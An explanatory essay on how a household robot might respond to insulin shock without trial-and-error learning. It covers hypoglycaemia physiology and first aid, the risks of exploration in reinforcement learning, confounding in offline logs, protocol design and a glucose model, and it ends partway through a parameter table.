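# How a Household Robot Can Handle Insulin Shock and Other Medical Emergencies Without Learning by Trial and Error

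## Insulin shock and the robot that might find it

Insulin shock is the everyday name for severe hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls so low that the person needs someone else's help. It is a side effect of the insulin that people with diabetes take to lower their blood sugar. Sometimes their blood sugar falls too far, which clouds their thinking and leaves them unable to treat themselves. Most of these episodes never reach a hospital. *Pharmacist Intervention for Safer Prescribing in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* reports that in type 2 diabetes, treatment happens mostly outside the medical system, which in practice means that a relative or colleague provides it.

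A household robot, which moves around a home and does physical work there, might one day be the only helper in the house during a medical emergency. It would have to respond correctly the first time, to an emergency it may never have encountered, because a wrong action could be fatal. How it can find the right response without trial and error is partly a question for robotics and decision theory, but the answer also depends on some medical facts.

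### How insulin treatment goes too far

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, the sugar in the blood, and stores hardly any. Insulin, a hormone from the pancreas, lowers blood glucose by letting muscle and fat take it up and by stopping the liver from releasing its own store. When blood glucose falls in a healthy person, the pancreas cuts its insulin output and releases glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. The body then releases adrenaline, which causes shaking and sweating that prompt people to eat something sweet.

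Type 1 diabetes destroys the cells that make insulin, so the person has to inject it or wear a pump. Injected insulin keeps working for hours, regardless of the person's blood sugar or whether they eat the expected meal. Berry, Liarakos and colleagues (2025), in *The challenge of assessing impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in diabetes*, attribute hypoglycaemia to this relative excess of insulin combined with weakened natural defences. Zucchini, Tumini and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents*, report that most people with type 1 diabetes lose the glucagon response within five years of diagnosis. Each episode of low blood sugar also weakens the body's reaction to the next.

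Insulin shock can come hours after its cause. Zucchini and colleagues report that the risk from moderate exercise is highest right after the activity and again 7 to 12 hours later; after drinking alcohol, blood sugar tends to fall 8 to 12 hours later. Someone who hiked in the afternoon or drank in the evening may therefore have an episode while asleep. People with type 2 diabetes are also at risk. Alagiakrishnan, Mereu and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults*, point out that people with advanced type 2 who no longer make their own insulin have severe episodes about as often as people with type 1, and that sulfonylureas, a family of diabetes tablets, can cause long episodes.

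### Levels, signs and speed

Doctors sort hypoglycaemia into three levels, which the American Diabetes Association's *Hypoglycemia* (2025), a one-page summary of its treatment standards, sets out as follows:

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| 1 | Blood glucose below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) but not below 54 |
| 2 | Blood glucose below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) |
| 3 | Altered mental or physical state that requires help, whatever the glucose reading |

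Insulin shock is level 3 hypoglycemia, which is defined by the person's condition rather than a glucose reading. A man who cannot say his own name at 58 mg/dL is at level 3, while a woman calmly eating a biscuit at 50 mg/dL is at level 2. No sensor can identify level 3 alone, because somebody has to look at the person. Hospitals also disagree about which reading calls for urgently notifying a doctor. Of the 73 hospitals that listed a low-glucose limit for adults in *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, 51 set it below 54 mg/dL, 15 set it at 54, and 7 set it higher.

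The signs fall into two groups. The autonomic signs, caused by the body's alarm reaction, include trembling, sweating, pallor and a pounding heart. The neuroglycopenic signs appear when the brain is short of glucose. They include poor concentration, blurred vision, slurred speech, confusion and an unsteady walk, and then seizure, loss of consciousness and sometimes death. Irritability and odd behaviour are also common. In the textbook order, which Berry and colleagues give, the hormonal defences start when blood glucose falls to about 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL), the autonomic signs at about 3.3 (60) and the neuroglycopenic signs at about 2.8 (50), so the person gets a warning while still able to act on it.

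Warning symptoms don't always come before confusion. Zucchini and colleagues cite a systematic review of young adults with type 1 diabetes in which both began at around 54 mg/dL. In people with impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia, which repeated episodes bring on, thinking becomes impaired before any symptom appears. Before they notice a problem, they can already be too confused to treat it.

The time from confusion to a seizure or coma can't be predicted reliably. It depends on how fast blood sugar is falling, how much insulin is still active and what the person last ate. Some people stay confused for a long while, and others collapse within minutes. The textbook thresholds for the first hormonal defence and the first brain symptoms are only 20 mg/dL apart. At a fast but realistic fall of 2 mg/dL a minute, blood sugar would drop from the first threshold to the second in about ten minutes.

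Older people often show fewer autonomic signs, such as sweating and trembling, and more signs of impaired brain function. Alagiakrishnan and colleagues list confusion, difficulty with routine tasks, behaviour that resembles dementia, and unexplained falls. Nonselective beta-blockers, which are used to treat high blood pressure, also mask the autonomic signs. A robot that waited for sweating and trembling would miss many cases in older people, who are the most likely to own one.

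### What a helper should do

The treatment is simple. The steps below come from the association's summary, except for calling an ambulance and caring for an unconscious person, which the summary doesn't cover and which I took from ordinary first-aid practice.

1. **Look at the person.** Do they respond, and can they swallow? Read a glucose meter or sensor if one is within reach, but do not hold up treatment to hunt for a number.
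2. **If they are awake and can swallow, give sugar by mouth.** The amount is 15 grams of something fast-acting: about 120 millilitres of fruit juice or ordinary soft drink, or four glucose tablets. Diet drinks are useless here.
3. **If they are unconscious, convulsing or too drowsy to swallow, put nothing in the mouth.** Juice can run into the airway and choke them. Turn them on their side.
4. **Give glucagon to anyone who cannot take sugar by mouth.** For an adult that means one 3 mg puff into a nostril or a 1 mg injection.
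5. **Call the emergency number.** For someone unconscious or convulsing, the call belongs to the same minute as the glucagon. For someone awake, call if the sugar does not bring a clear improvement.
6. **Check again after 15 minutes.** Repeat the sugar until the glucose has recovered. After glucagon, give sugar by mouth as soon as the person is alert enough to swallow it.

Step 4 used to be the hardest. The older kit contains glucagon powder that the helper must mix with sterile water, in several stages, before injecting it. The nasal version needs no mixing and works about as well, according to a meta-analysis that Zucchini and colleagues cite, and in simulations people gave it faster. The American Diabetes Association says people without medical training can give glucagon safely, and recommends it for anyone "unable or unwilling" to take carbohydrate by mouth, which includes a confused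 person who pushes the glass away.

According to AACE's *Scenario 3*, a training summary for clinicians, the association's 2026 standards say that doctors should prescribe glucagon to everyone who uses insulin, prefer ready-to-use forms, and make sure that the people around the patient know where it is and how to give it. A robot would need at least the same information, because it can't use a glucagon spray it can't find. The same edition newly recommends that first-aid kits contain oral glucose (Guideline Central, 2025).

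Glucagon may work less well after a long fast, which is one reason for step 5. The drug contains no sugar; it makes the liver release its stored sugar, and a long fast may have emptied that store. Zucchini and colleagues write that intravenous glucose works better in that case, but a household cannot provide it. Injected glucagon also commonly causes nausea and vomiting, which is another reason to keep an unconscious person on one side.

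This sequence must never include insulin. The mistake is easy to make, since many people know only that diabetics "need their insulin." Too much insulin caused the collapse, and another dose would keep moving glucose out of the blood for hours, leaving less for the brain. Nobody could remove the insulin once it was given. Hospital staff are cautious with insulin even when blood sugar is high. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* advises them to give an extra dose of rapid insulin only when more than three hours have passed since the last one, because overlapping doses add up and can cause low blood sugar later.

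### Conditions that look the same

A helper who finds someone confused or unconscious can't tell from that alone whether the cause is insulin shock, because four other conditions can look much the same.

| Condition | What it shares with insulin shock | What tends to set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Slurred speech, confusion, loss of balance | Sudden onset, with a droop or weakness on one side; low sugar occasionally causes that too |
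| Alcohol | Slurring, staggering, drowsiness, odd behaviour | Smell, bottles, a known evening out; but drinking can also bring on low sugar |
| Very high blood sugar | Drowsiness and confusion, in the end coma, in someone who also has diabetes | Builds up over hours or days, with thirst, vomiting and deep, fast breathing |
| Epileptic seizure | Convulsions, followed by a dazed spell | Known epilepsy, a normal glucose reading, recovery without sugar |

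Most of the entries in the right-hand column are tendencies, and two of them have an exception. The person may also have two problems at once, as when a man's blood sugar drops on the stairs and he falls and injures his head. A finger-prick meter narrows down the possible causes most, because it can use a drop of blood to show within seconds whether blood sugar is low. But someone has to find the meter and prick the finger, which a neighbour could do more easily than a robot with a gripper.

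### How often it happens, and to whom

In *Time below range alone is insufficient to identify severe hypoglycaemia risk*, Canha, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) followed 848 adults in France with type 1 diabetes, all from the long-running SFDT1 cohort. A year after joining, 99 of them (11.7%) reported having had at least one low-sugar episode that required someone's help. Of the 99, 41 had one episode, 35 had two or three, and 23 had more than three.

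Within the year, 17.6% of people with impaired awareness of low blood sugar had a severe episode, compared with 8.9% of those who could still feel their sugar dropping. A previous episode was a stronger predictor, as 25 of the 68 people who had needed help in the year before they joined needed it again. The share of time a person's glucose spent below 70 mg/dL, which doctors watch closely, predicted little on its own: 12.1% of those who were hardly ever low had a severe episode, compared with 14.6% of those who were low most often. People with normal awareness need watching too. Of the 99 people who had an episode, 46 had normal awareness when the study began, because there are many more such people.

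These figures depend on people remembering their episodes and reporting them honestly. More people failed to return the one-year questionnaire (1,079) than entered the analysis, and Canha and colleagues cannot tell whether this made the result too high or too low. They cite rates of 4% from a British audit and 20% from an American survey. Berry and colleagues find a range of 6% to 20% a year in recent work on type 1 diabetes. They also note that reported episodes fell by 55% after the European Union changed its driving rules, presumably because people could now lose their licence if they answered honestly.

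Counting episodes instead of people gives a higher figure, since a few people have many. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* cites 36 to 41 severe episodes per 100 patient-years in type 1 diabetes, an average of about one per person every two and a half years. But in the French cohort, nearly nine people in ten went the whole year without one, so a robot in a typical home with one insulin user could go for years without seeing insulin shock.

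### What a glucose sensor adds

Every participant in the French analysis wore a glucose sensor, a device on the skin that estimates blood sugar every few minutes and can sound an alarm, but one in nine still needed rescuing. Berry and colleagues cite randomised trials in which sensors reduced severe episodes in people with impaired awareness or a history of such episodes, and studies of everyday use in Belgium, Norway and the United Kingdom with similar results. The American Diabetes Association advised sensors for people on insulin in 2025, and for 2026 it recommends them from the onset of diabetes for anyone who could benefit.

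Part of the reason is that the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, not in the blood, as *Implementation of Guidelines and a Decision Support Tool for Blood Glucose Monitoring* explains. Glucose in that fluid lags blood glucose by several minutes. If blood sugar is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the delay is ten minutes, the display shows 70 when the blood is already at 50. Zucchini and colleagues add that all sensors lose accuracy at low values and during exercise, which is when an insulin user most needs an accurate reading. An early alarm makes up for some of this. The hospital position statement sets it at 80 mg/dL for most patients, well above the level at which anyone is in danger.

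The rest of the reason is that an alarm works only if somebody wakes up, believes it and eats. This is the most promising gap for a robot to fill, since many sensors can already send their readings to a phone, and a robot in the house could receive the same signal and check on the person. It would arrive knowing the person's glucose reading, its trend and that they take insulin, which is more than most strangers would know. It would still have to judge what state the person was in.

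### Home robots in 2026

The robots now in homes do much less than that. Stretch, from the Californian company Hello Robot, is a wheeled base with an upright mast, a telescoping arm and a gripper. One helps a couple in their home in New Hampshire. Some of that help would carry over to an emergency, since a robot that can bring a drink can also bring juice. But Stretch's arm lifts only about two kilograms, and an arm that light cannot turn an unconscious adult on their side.

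Another kind of home robot responds to a call for help by connecting the person with family. This covers one step of the sequence, and only if the person can call for help. Someone in a coma cannot, and someone with impaired awareness may see no reason to. Even when the robot places the call, help depends on whether a relative answers and knows what to do.

People still only hope that household robots will be able to recognise insulin shock, judge whether someone can swallow and give glucagon. Advertising tends to make it hard to tell these hopes from what the robots can do now. When the company 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it presented the robot as a general household helper and planned to have a remote human operator guide it through chores it could not yet do alone. That arrangement may work well for folding laundry, but neither it nor a video of folded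 laundry is evidence that a robot could deal with a medical emergency unaided.

Before a robot can help in an emergency, engineers have to give it a suitable policy, the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. A policy can be a simple page of if-then instructions or a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret. A popular way to produce one is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, gets a score for the results, and keeps the actions that score higher. This requires exploration, which means taking an action to find out what it does rather than because it looks best. A robot learning to load a dishwasher explores by gripping a plate at a new angle, and sometimes the plate breaks. Beside an unconscious person, exploration could mean pouring juice into the mouth of someone who cannot swallow, or withholding glucagon once to see whether it was needed.

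## Why trial and error fails in an emergency

Roboticists recognized the problem with trial and error well before anyone sold a humanoid robot for the home. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) points out that a reinforcement learner has to perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, which is unacceptable in a robot working close to people. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) adds that a robot learning without a model of its world cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one.

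The argument against learning emergency care this way has four premises:

1. Learning by trial and error takes many trials.
2. One home supplies almost no emergencies to learn from.
3. Some errors are permanent.
4. The outcome often reveals little about the action, because a person may recover despite a wrong one.

The argument against trial and error depends mostly on the fact that some errors are permanent. Its other premises are weaker, because recent robots need far fewer trials than older ones did, and a shortage of emergencies in one home matters less if thousands of robots share their experience.

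### How many trials a robot needs

For years, the evidence suggested that robots needed an enormous number of attempts to learn by trial and error. QT-Opt, a 2018 system that learned to pick up objects, used more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). In *Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios* (Ye, Sandoval and colleagues, 2024), a simulated arm had to wipe a table with a cup in the way. Ordinary reinforcement learning had still not mastered the task after 100,000 steps, even though the table had only six squares.

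For the best recent result, by contrast, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, started with a large model that other researchers had already trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. They let the robot practise eight tasks, including flipping a plastic egg in a pan and pushing a flower stem into a wine bottle. After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice per task, it succeeded in all 30 test attempts at each one, up from about 20 in 30 before the practice.

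A robot no longer always needs hundreds of thousands of attempts, but those 19 minutes depended on a good deal of help. Where the model was weak at a task, people first demonstrated it until the robot succeeded about 40% of the time. An operator took over when the robot went wrong, a program judged each attempt with more than 95% accuracy, and people reset the scene between attempts. Nobody can return a person in a coma to their earlier condition so that the robot can try again. Thirty successes in a row is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a robot that fails one time in ten would still manage it about 4% of the time.

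A robot could still learn by trial and error to grip a glucagon spray and place it in a dummy's nostril, but practicing on a dummy cannot teach it when to use the spray.

### How rarely one home supplies an emergency

In the French cohort that Canha and colleagues followed, 11.7% of adults with type 1 diabetes had at least one severe episode in a year. If episodes occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). Setting this equal to 0.117 gives λ ≈ 0.124, so a robot in the home of one such adult would go about eight years, on average, before its first episode.

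Ten thousand such homes would have a total of about 1,240 episodes a year. If their robots pooled what they learned and explored 5% of the time, they would act at random in about 62 of those episodes, assuming one decision per episode. But the first-aid sequence has six steps, and a robot that explored 5% of the time at each step would act at random at least once in about 26% of episodes, or roughly 330 a year.

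Some people have several episodes, so real episodes are not independent. Counting the French answers "two or three" as two and "more than three" as four gives at least 203 episodes, or 0.24 per person per year, which is nearly twice the figure above. People who had an episode in the year before joining the study had about six times the odds of another, after Canha and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, insulin treatment and social vulnerability. The same calculation for each group gives an average wait of about two years in homes with a recent episode and about ten years in the others.

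The imagined fleet would therefore see closer to 2,400 episodes a year and make about 120 random choices, assuming one decision per episode. It would learn less from each episode, though, because many would involve the same people, with the same insulin and habits. These estimates also assume that the robot is present, but some episodes happen at work or in the car. Even so, pooling would largely solve the shortage of cases. The objection to random choices would remain, since each would still involve somebody who needed help.

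### What makes an error irreversible

Researchers usually describe a learning robot's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call such a process ergodic if, for any two states s and s′, some policy takes the robot from s to s′ with probability 1. In an ergodic world, the robot can eventually recover from any mistake. They observed that most exploration methods of the time assumed ergodicity, although most physical systems would break before exploring much. A robot helicopter that crashes, for example, cannot repair itself and take off again.

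An irreversible mistake, in these terms, is an action that leads to a state from which no policy leads back. This includes death, but also breaking a plate, so the definition is useful only once somebody has decided which state is worth returning to, which Moldovan and Abbeel call the home state. They call a policy δ-safe if, when somebody interrupts it, another policy can return the system to the home state with probability at least δ. The home state for the helicopter is having landed in one piece, and for a household robot it would be that the person is awake and stable.

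A list of safe actions would not be enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with an example. In insulin shock, waiting 15 minutes after giving juice is correct if the robot then checks the person and gives more sugar if needed, but dangerous if the robot's policy is to keep waiting.

A robot that finds its owner unconscious from insulin shock starts outside the home state, unlike a helicopter learning to fly, which starts on the ground and can stay there indefinitely. The chance of getting back to the home state shrinks while the owner's brain is short of glucose. Doing nothing is also an action, and it may be fatal. δ would also have to be very high. With δ at 0.99, a fleet that met 1,240 episodes a year could fail to bring back about 12 people and still satisfy the definition.

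### Why a good average allows a fatal error

Guarantees in learning theory often concern regret, the total gap between the learner's performance and that of a reference policy, usually the best one. A standard goal is sublinear regret, where the average gap per decision shrinks towards zero. Suppose the number of fatal errors made by a fleet of robots equals the square root of the number of episodes. The fleet makes 100 fatal errors in the first 10,000 episodes, a rate of 1%, and 1,000 in the first million, a rate of 0.1%. The guarantee holds because the average keeps improving, even though the number of deaths keeps rising.

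An older standard, asymptotic optimality, requires a learner to eventually act as well as possible in any environment from some broad class, given the situation it is then in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this gives the learner no reason to avoid traps. Once it is caught in one, all its actions are equally bad, so they all count as optimal. If a robot's owner has died and no action can help, the standard counts whatever the robot does next as optimal.

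*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that the worry about traps is justified for agents that are sure to become optimal in any environment a computer could describe. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-perfect reward forever. Under that assumption, for any given event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The result concerns unlimited time and agents that rule nothing out in advance, so it doesn't predict what a particular household robot will do next year. But it gives a strong reason to let the robot rule some things out from the start.

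A high average reward per trip can hide the risk to a single robot over its lifetime. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a quick route through a crowd or a slow route around it. The quick route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the slow one 80, but each trip on the quick route carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A robot that always took the quick route would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. From the 23rd trip on, the slow route has the higher average total, because a destroyed robot earns nothing more.

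In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score each decision by its probability of avoiding catastrophe, then multiply the scores to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all decisions. A policy that is 99.9% safe in each episode has only a 29% chance of getting through 1,240 episodes without a catastrophe. The learner can ask a mentor, either a person or a system, what to do. They want the learner's total shortfall against this mentor to shrink towards zero, which is stricter than the usual goal of shrinking the average shortfall towards zero. They also assume that the learner never sees the probabilities, since in real life one observes only whether a catastrophe happened.

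### What a recovery reveals

A robot that sees only outcomes can easily draw the wrong conclusion. People sometimes recover without the right treatment because the insulin wears off, the liver releases stored sugar, or an ambulance arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that 97% of people recover after the right action and 90% after a wrong one. If the robot starts out 50% confident that its action was right, seeing the person recover should raise its confidence to only 52%. It would learn far more from a death, which should make it 77% confident that the action was wrong.

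The fleet's random choices would not settle such questions quickly either. Suppose a bad action raises the death rate from 1% to 2%. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 1,500 trials of the bad action. If the fleet spread its 62 random choices a year over five possible actions, it would try each one about 12 times a year. Getting the answer would take more than a century, and the experiment would have caused about 15 deaths by then.

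A robot could learn from ordinary recoveries without waiting to see who lives, because a glucose reading 15 minutes after treatment is good evidence of whether the sugar worked. But the reading covers only part of what matters. A drowsy man may swallow most of his juice and inhale the rest. His glucose rises, so the robot records a success, and the lung infection appears days later. Or he may have been drunk rather than low on blood sugar, in which case the robot credits the juice even though he would have woken up without it.

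### Safe exploration

A robot can still try new actions through safe exploration, which means trying them only where it has good reason to expect that it can return to a safe state. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from situations known to be safe and cautiously expands to others. The researchers tested it on a rover exploring an unknown map. The method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is more plausible for a rover than for a human body.

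A household robot could learn a lot by trial and error on a quiet afternoon. It could find the fastest route to the kitchen, learn which carton its gripper can open, check where the glucagon is, and find out which neighbour answers the phone. If an attempt failed, it could try again. It could also ask its owner, while she is well, to practise answering its questions. During an actual emergency, it would have to avoid experimenting with treatment, because it would no longer be starting from a safe situation.

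Random exploration by a robot would lack the limits placed on medical experiments in emergencies. A clinical trial normally compares treatments that doctors have reason to think are about equally good, under ethical review and with a plan for stopping early, so a trial of nasal against injected glucagon is reasonable. Random exploration would also try actions that doctors already know to be harmful.

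Ruling out known dangers makes exploration safer and faster. When Ye and colleagues gave their simulated arm warnings of which actions would lead to failure, it learned to wipe the six-square table, a task at which ordinary reinforcement learning had failed. They generated the warnings artificially, with 90% accuracy. That accuracy was good enough for a simulated cup, but a robot that missed one dangerous action in ten would be unacceptable beside a patient.

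*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show why a learner can't rely on its own failures for warnings. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which. Theorists have avoided this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the learner prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help. Mistakes in handling insulin shock can be irreversible, so a household robot needs prior knowledge, help, or both.

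### Learning from fleet logs

The strongest objection to this argument is that a robot can learn from experience without experimenting. A company could collect records of what people and robots did in thousands of emergencies and what happened next, then train a better policy on them. Engineers call this offline reinforcement learning, and it already works for other household tasks.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the company Physical Intelligence. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure and sometimes step in to correct it. A second model learns from these records to predict how far the robot is from success at each moment. The robot's policy then trains on all the data, including the failures, with markers on the actions that led to more progress than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, this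 more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

The method would only partly carry over to medical emergencies. The robot improved through fresh attempts at tasks where a failure meant a spoiled coffee or a badly folded shirt, and people can usually tell whether a shirt is folded. Its initial training also used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. If an episode lasts half an hour, 2,400 a year would provide only about 1,200 hours.

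Even plentiful logs can be misleading, because helpers don't choose treatments at random. Those who have glucagon in the house tend to give it to the people who look worst. The invented figures below show how this distorts a simple comparison of treatments.

| Condition when found | Recovered within 30 minutes, with glucagon | Recovered within 30 minutes, without glucagon |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 19 of 20 (95%) | 702 of 780 (90%) |
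| Unconscious | 126 of 180 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Everyone | 145 of 200 (73%) | 710 of 800 (89%) |

Glucagon does better in both groups, yet it looks harmful in the combined figures. This happens because the person's condition influences both the treatment and the outcome, a problem called confounding. Comparing people in the same condition corrects the error, but only if the log includes that condition. If a daughter gave glucagon because her father's breathing sounded wrong, and nobody recorded the breathing, collecting more logs of the same kind won't correct the error.

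Confounding could even make insulin look like a good treatment for insulin shock. Very high blood sugar can look like insulin shock, and it is treated partly with insulin. A learner trained only on records such as "confused, has diabetes, received insulin, got better" might conclude that insulin helps in both conditions. The logs would contain hardly any cases showing otherwise, since helpers rarely give insulin to someone whose blood sugar is known to be low.

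More generally, the data don't show what happens after actions that nobody tried, so a learned policy has to extrapolate from cases that look similar. Engineers can limit this extrapolation by keeping the policy close to what the data cover, but this also limits what it can learn. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, a method held to behaviour already in its data averaged 19 successes in 30 attempts on the tasks where they tried it, while their own less restricted method averaged 30. That limitation is a serious handicap for a robot that folds laundry, but I think it is worth accepting in an emergency.

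Engineers can log everything a robot's policy used to make a choice, whereas people often act for reasons that nobody writes down. But people's actions vary more. A robot that always follows the same protocol does the same thing whenever the recorded situation is the same, so its logs contain no alternative action to compare. Accidents may supply some of the missing comparisons, such as when a glucagon spray turns out to have expired or a robot arrives ten minutes late because its battery was flat.

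Logs are most useful for questions that don't require comparing treatments. They can show how often an alarm was false, how long the robot took to reach the bedroom, how many calls went unanswered and how often glucose was still low after the first glass of juice. Engineers could use these findings to improve a protocol without risking anyone's life. But they would have to write the initial protocol without fleet logs, because the first robot to find its owner unconscious will have none to learn from.

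## Protocols, body models and simulators

The first robot to face insulin shock will need its knowledge before it leaves the factory. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, express the engineer's task as a formula. The engineer looks for the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

∑ V(π, w) · P(w), added up over every possible world w

A world w is everything about a situation that matters to the robot: the state of the house and the people in it, the robot's objective, and the laws by which things change. P(w) is the probability that the robot will meet that world, and V(π, w) is how much we value the result of following policy π in it. In one world the owner is asleep with normal blood sugar. In another she is unconscious and the glucagon is in the drawer, and in a third somebody has moved it. The policy can use the robot's whole history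 of observations. This helps because a napping woman and a woman in a coma can look the same to a camera, and an alarm ten minutes earlier may be the only observation that distinguishes them.

The formula does not specify how to find π. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe methods that range from designing the software by hand, using knowledge of mathematics, physics and psychology, to simulating the possible worlds and letting a general learning algorithm find a policy. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez favour a mixture in which engineers design the structure and a learning algorithm fills in the parts. For insulin shock, the mixture could include a protocol, a model of how glucose responds to treatment, and practice in simulated homes.

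### From first-aid steps to a program

First-aid instructions rely on the helper's judgement. A neighbour can follow "if they can swallow", but a programmer has to specify which observation would show this, how long the robot should wait for it and what the robot should do if it never comes. The version below adds these details to the sequence in the first section. Its time limits are illustrative, and a clinician would have to set the real ones.

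| Step | Condition to sense | Action | Time limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach her | Glucose alarm, call for help or sound of a fall | Go to her | 1 minute | Call the emergency number and keep trying |
| 2. Test her response | She answers to her name and lifts a hand when asked | If yes, step 3; if no, step 4 | 20 seconds | Count silence as no |
| 3. Give sugar | She is awake, sitting up and able to hold a glass | Hand her 120 ml of juice | 3 minutes | Step 4 |
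| 4. Rescue | She is unresponsive, convulsing or unable to swallow | Call the emergency number and give nasal glucagon | 1 minute for the call, 2 for the spray | Tell the operator what is missing |
| 5. Check again | Glucose reading and response, 15 minutes after treatment | If glucose is low and she can swallow, step 3; if she does not respond, update the operator | Repeat every 15 minutes until she recovers | Without a reading, go by her response |

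Suppose a woman's glucose sensor sounds an alarm at 2:10 in the morning. The robot reaches her bed in 40 seconds, says her name and asks her to lift a hand. She mutters, but her hand stays still for 20 seconds, so the robot goes to step 4. It calls the emergency number on its speaker and opens the drawer where it saw the spray on its last weekly check. By 2:13 it has given the dose and told the operator the time and the glucose reading. It also says it can't turn her on her side. At 2:24 she opens her eyes, answers and sits up, so the robot hands her juice. At 2:28 her glucose is 85 mg/dL and she can say what day it is.

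A programmer would write this protocol as a finite-state machine, which is a list of stages with rules for moving between them. If the protocol has five steps and each succeeds or times out, there are at most 32 routes through a single pass, so a doctor could read every route before the company sold any robots. Nobody could do that with a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements.

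The stages can also be combined with learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) describes "reward machines", which track a learning agent's progress through a task, for example that it has fetched the coffee but not yet the mail. A robot could learn the hand movements for each stage while the order of the stages stayed fixed.

Even a correct protocol can fail if the robot's observations are wrong. Yu and colleagues note that much of the work on learning such machines assumes detectors that never err, which are hard to build. If a robot makes five checks, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

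### Where the protocol breaks

The glucagon may be missing because someone used it, moved it or threw it away when it expired. Under the fallback in step 4, the robot can then only phone for help while the woman is unconscious. Adding another branch to the program wouldn't supply the drug, but the weekly check could have shown that it was missing while there was still time to get more from a pharmacy.

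If a man collapses halfway up the stairs, a robot on wheels can't reach him, and one that can climb might make him fall if it turned him on his side. The programmer can add branches for the stairs, the bath and a locked door, but each branch has to cover every combination of the other conditions. Four places, three levels of response, three states of the spray (ready, missing or expired) and a phone that works or doesn't already make 72 situations.

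Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez see this growth as the main reason general-purpose policies are so hard to write or learn. They would give the robot separate pieces of knowledge to combine on the spot. One module might test whether the robot can reach the man's face, and another whether moving him could make him fall. A planner would then search for actions that pass both tests. Planning takes time, so they also suggest storing the solutions to common problems. A protocol can be the stored solution for the usual case, while the planner handles cases like the man on the stairs.

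The man may also have two conditions at once, such as low blood sugar and a head injury from the fall. The robot gives glucagon and his glucose climbs to 95, but he still doesn't answer. If the protocol ended as soon as the reading was normal, the robot would record a success and leave him there, so it has to check that he is responsive as well as that his glucose is normal before it finishes. It would also help if the robot could predict how his glucose should change after the glucagon. If his glucose rises as predicted and he stays unconscious, low sugar is probably not the whole explanation.

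### Bergman's minimal model

Physiologists have had a simple model for making such predictions since the late 1970s. Bergman (2021), in *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation*, recalls building it with the Italian engineer Claudio Cobelli over six weeks in the summer of 1978. They wanted the simplest equations that were consistent with known physiology and could be fitted to one test on one person. Bergman's laboratory had injected sugar into a vein and sampled the blood every minute for three hours. They could not explain the results until they added a delay to insulin's action. Experiments in Bergman's laboratory later traced the delay to insulin's slow passage from the blood into the fluid around the cells.

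Zahedifar and Keymasi Khalaji (2022), in *Control of blood glucose induced by meals for type-1 diabetics*, use a version for people whose insulin comes from outside the body:

dG/dt = −p₁(G − G_b) − X·G + D

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃(I − I_b)

dI/dt = −n(I − I_b) + u

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for their patient |
|---|---|---|
| G | Glucose in the blood | Changes, in mg/dL |
| X | Strength of insulin's action in the tissues | Changes, per minute |
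| I | Insulin in the blood | Changes, in μU/mL |
| D | Glucose arriving from food | Depends on the meal |
| u | Insulin arriving from injection or pump | Depends on the dose |
| G_b, I_b | Baseline glucose and insulin | 90 mg/dL, 7 μU/mL |
| p₁ | Rate at which glucose returns to baseline without extra insulin | 0 per minute |
| p₂ | Rate at which insulin's action fades | 0.0142 per minute |
| p₃ | Rate at which extra insulin in the blood builds up that action | 0.000015 mL/μU per minute² |
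| n | Rate at which insulin leaves the blood | 0.2814 per minute |

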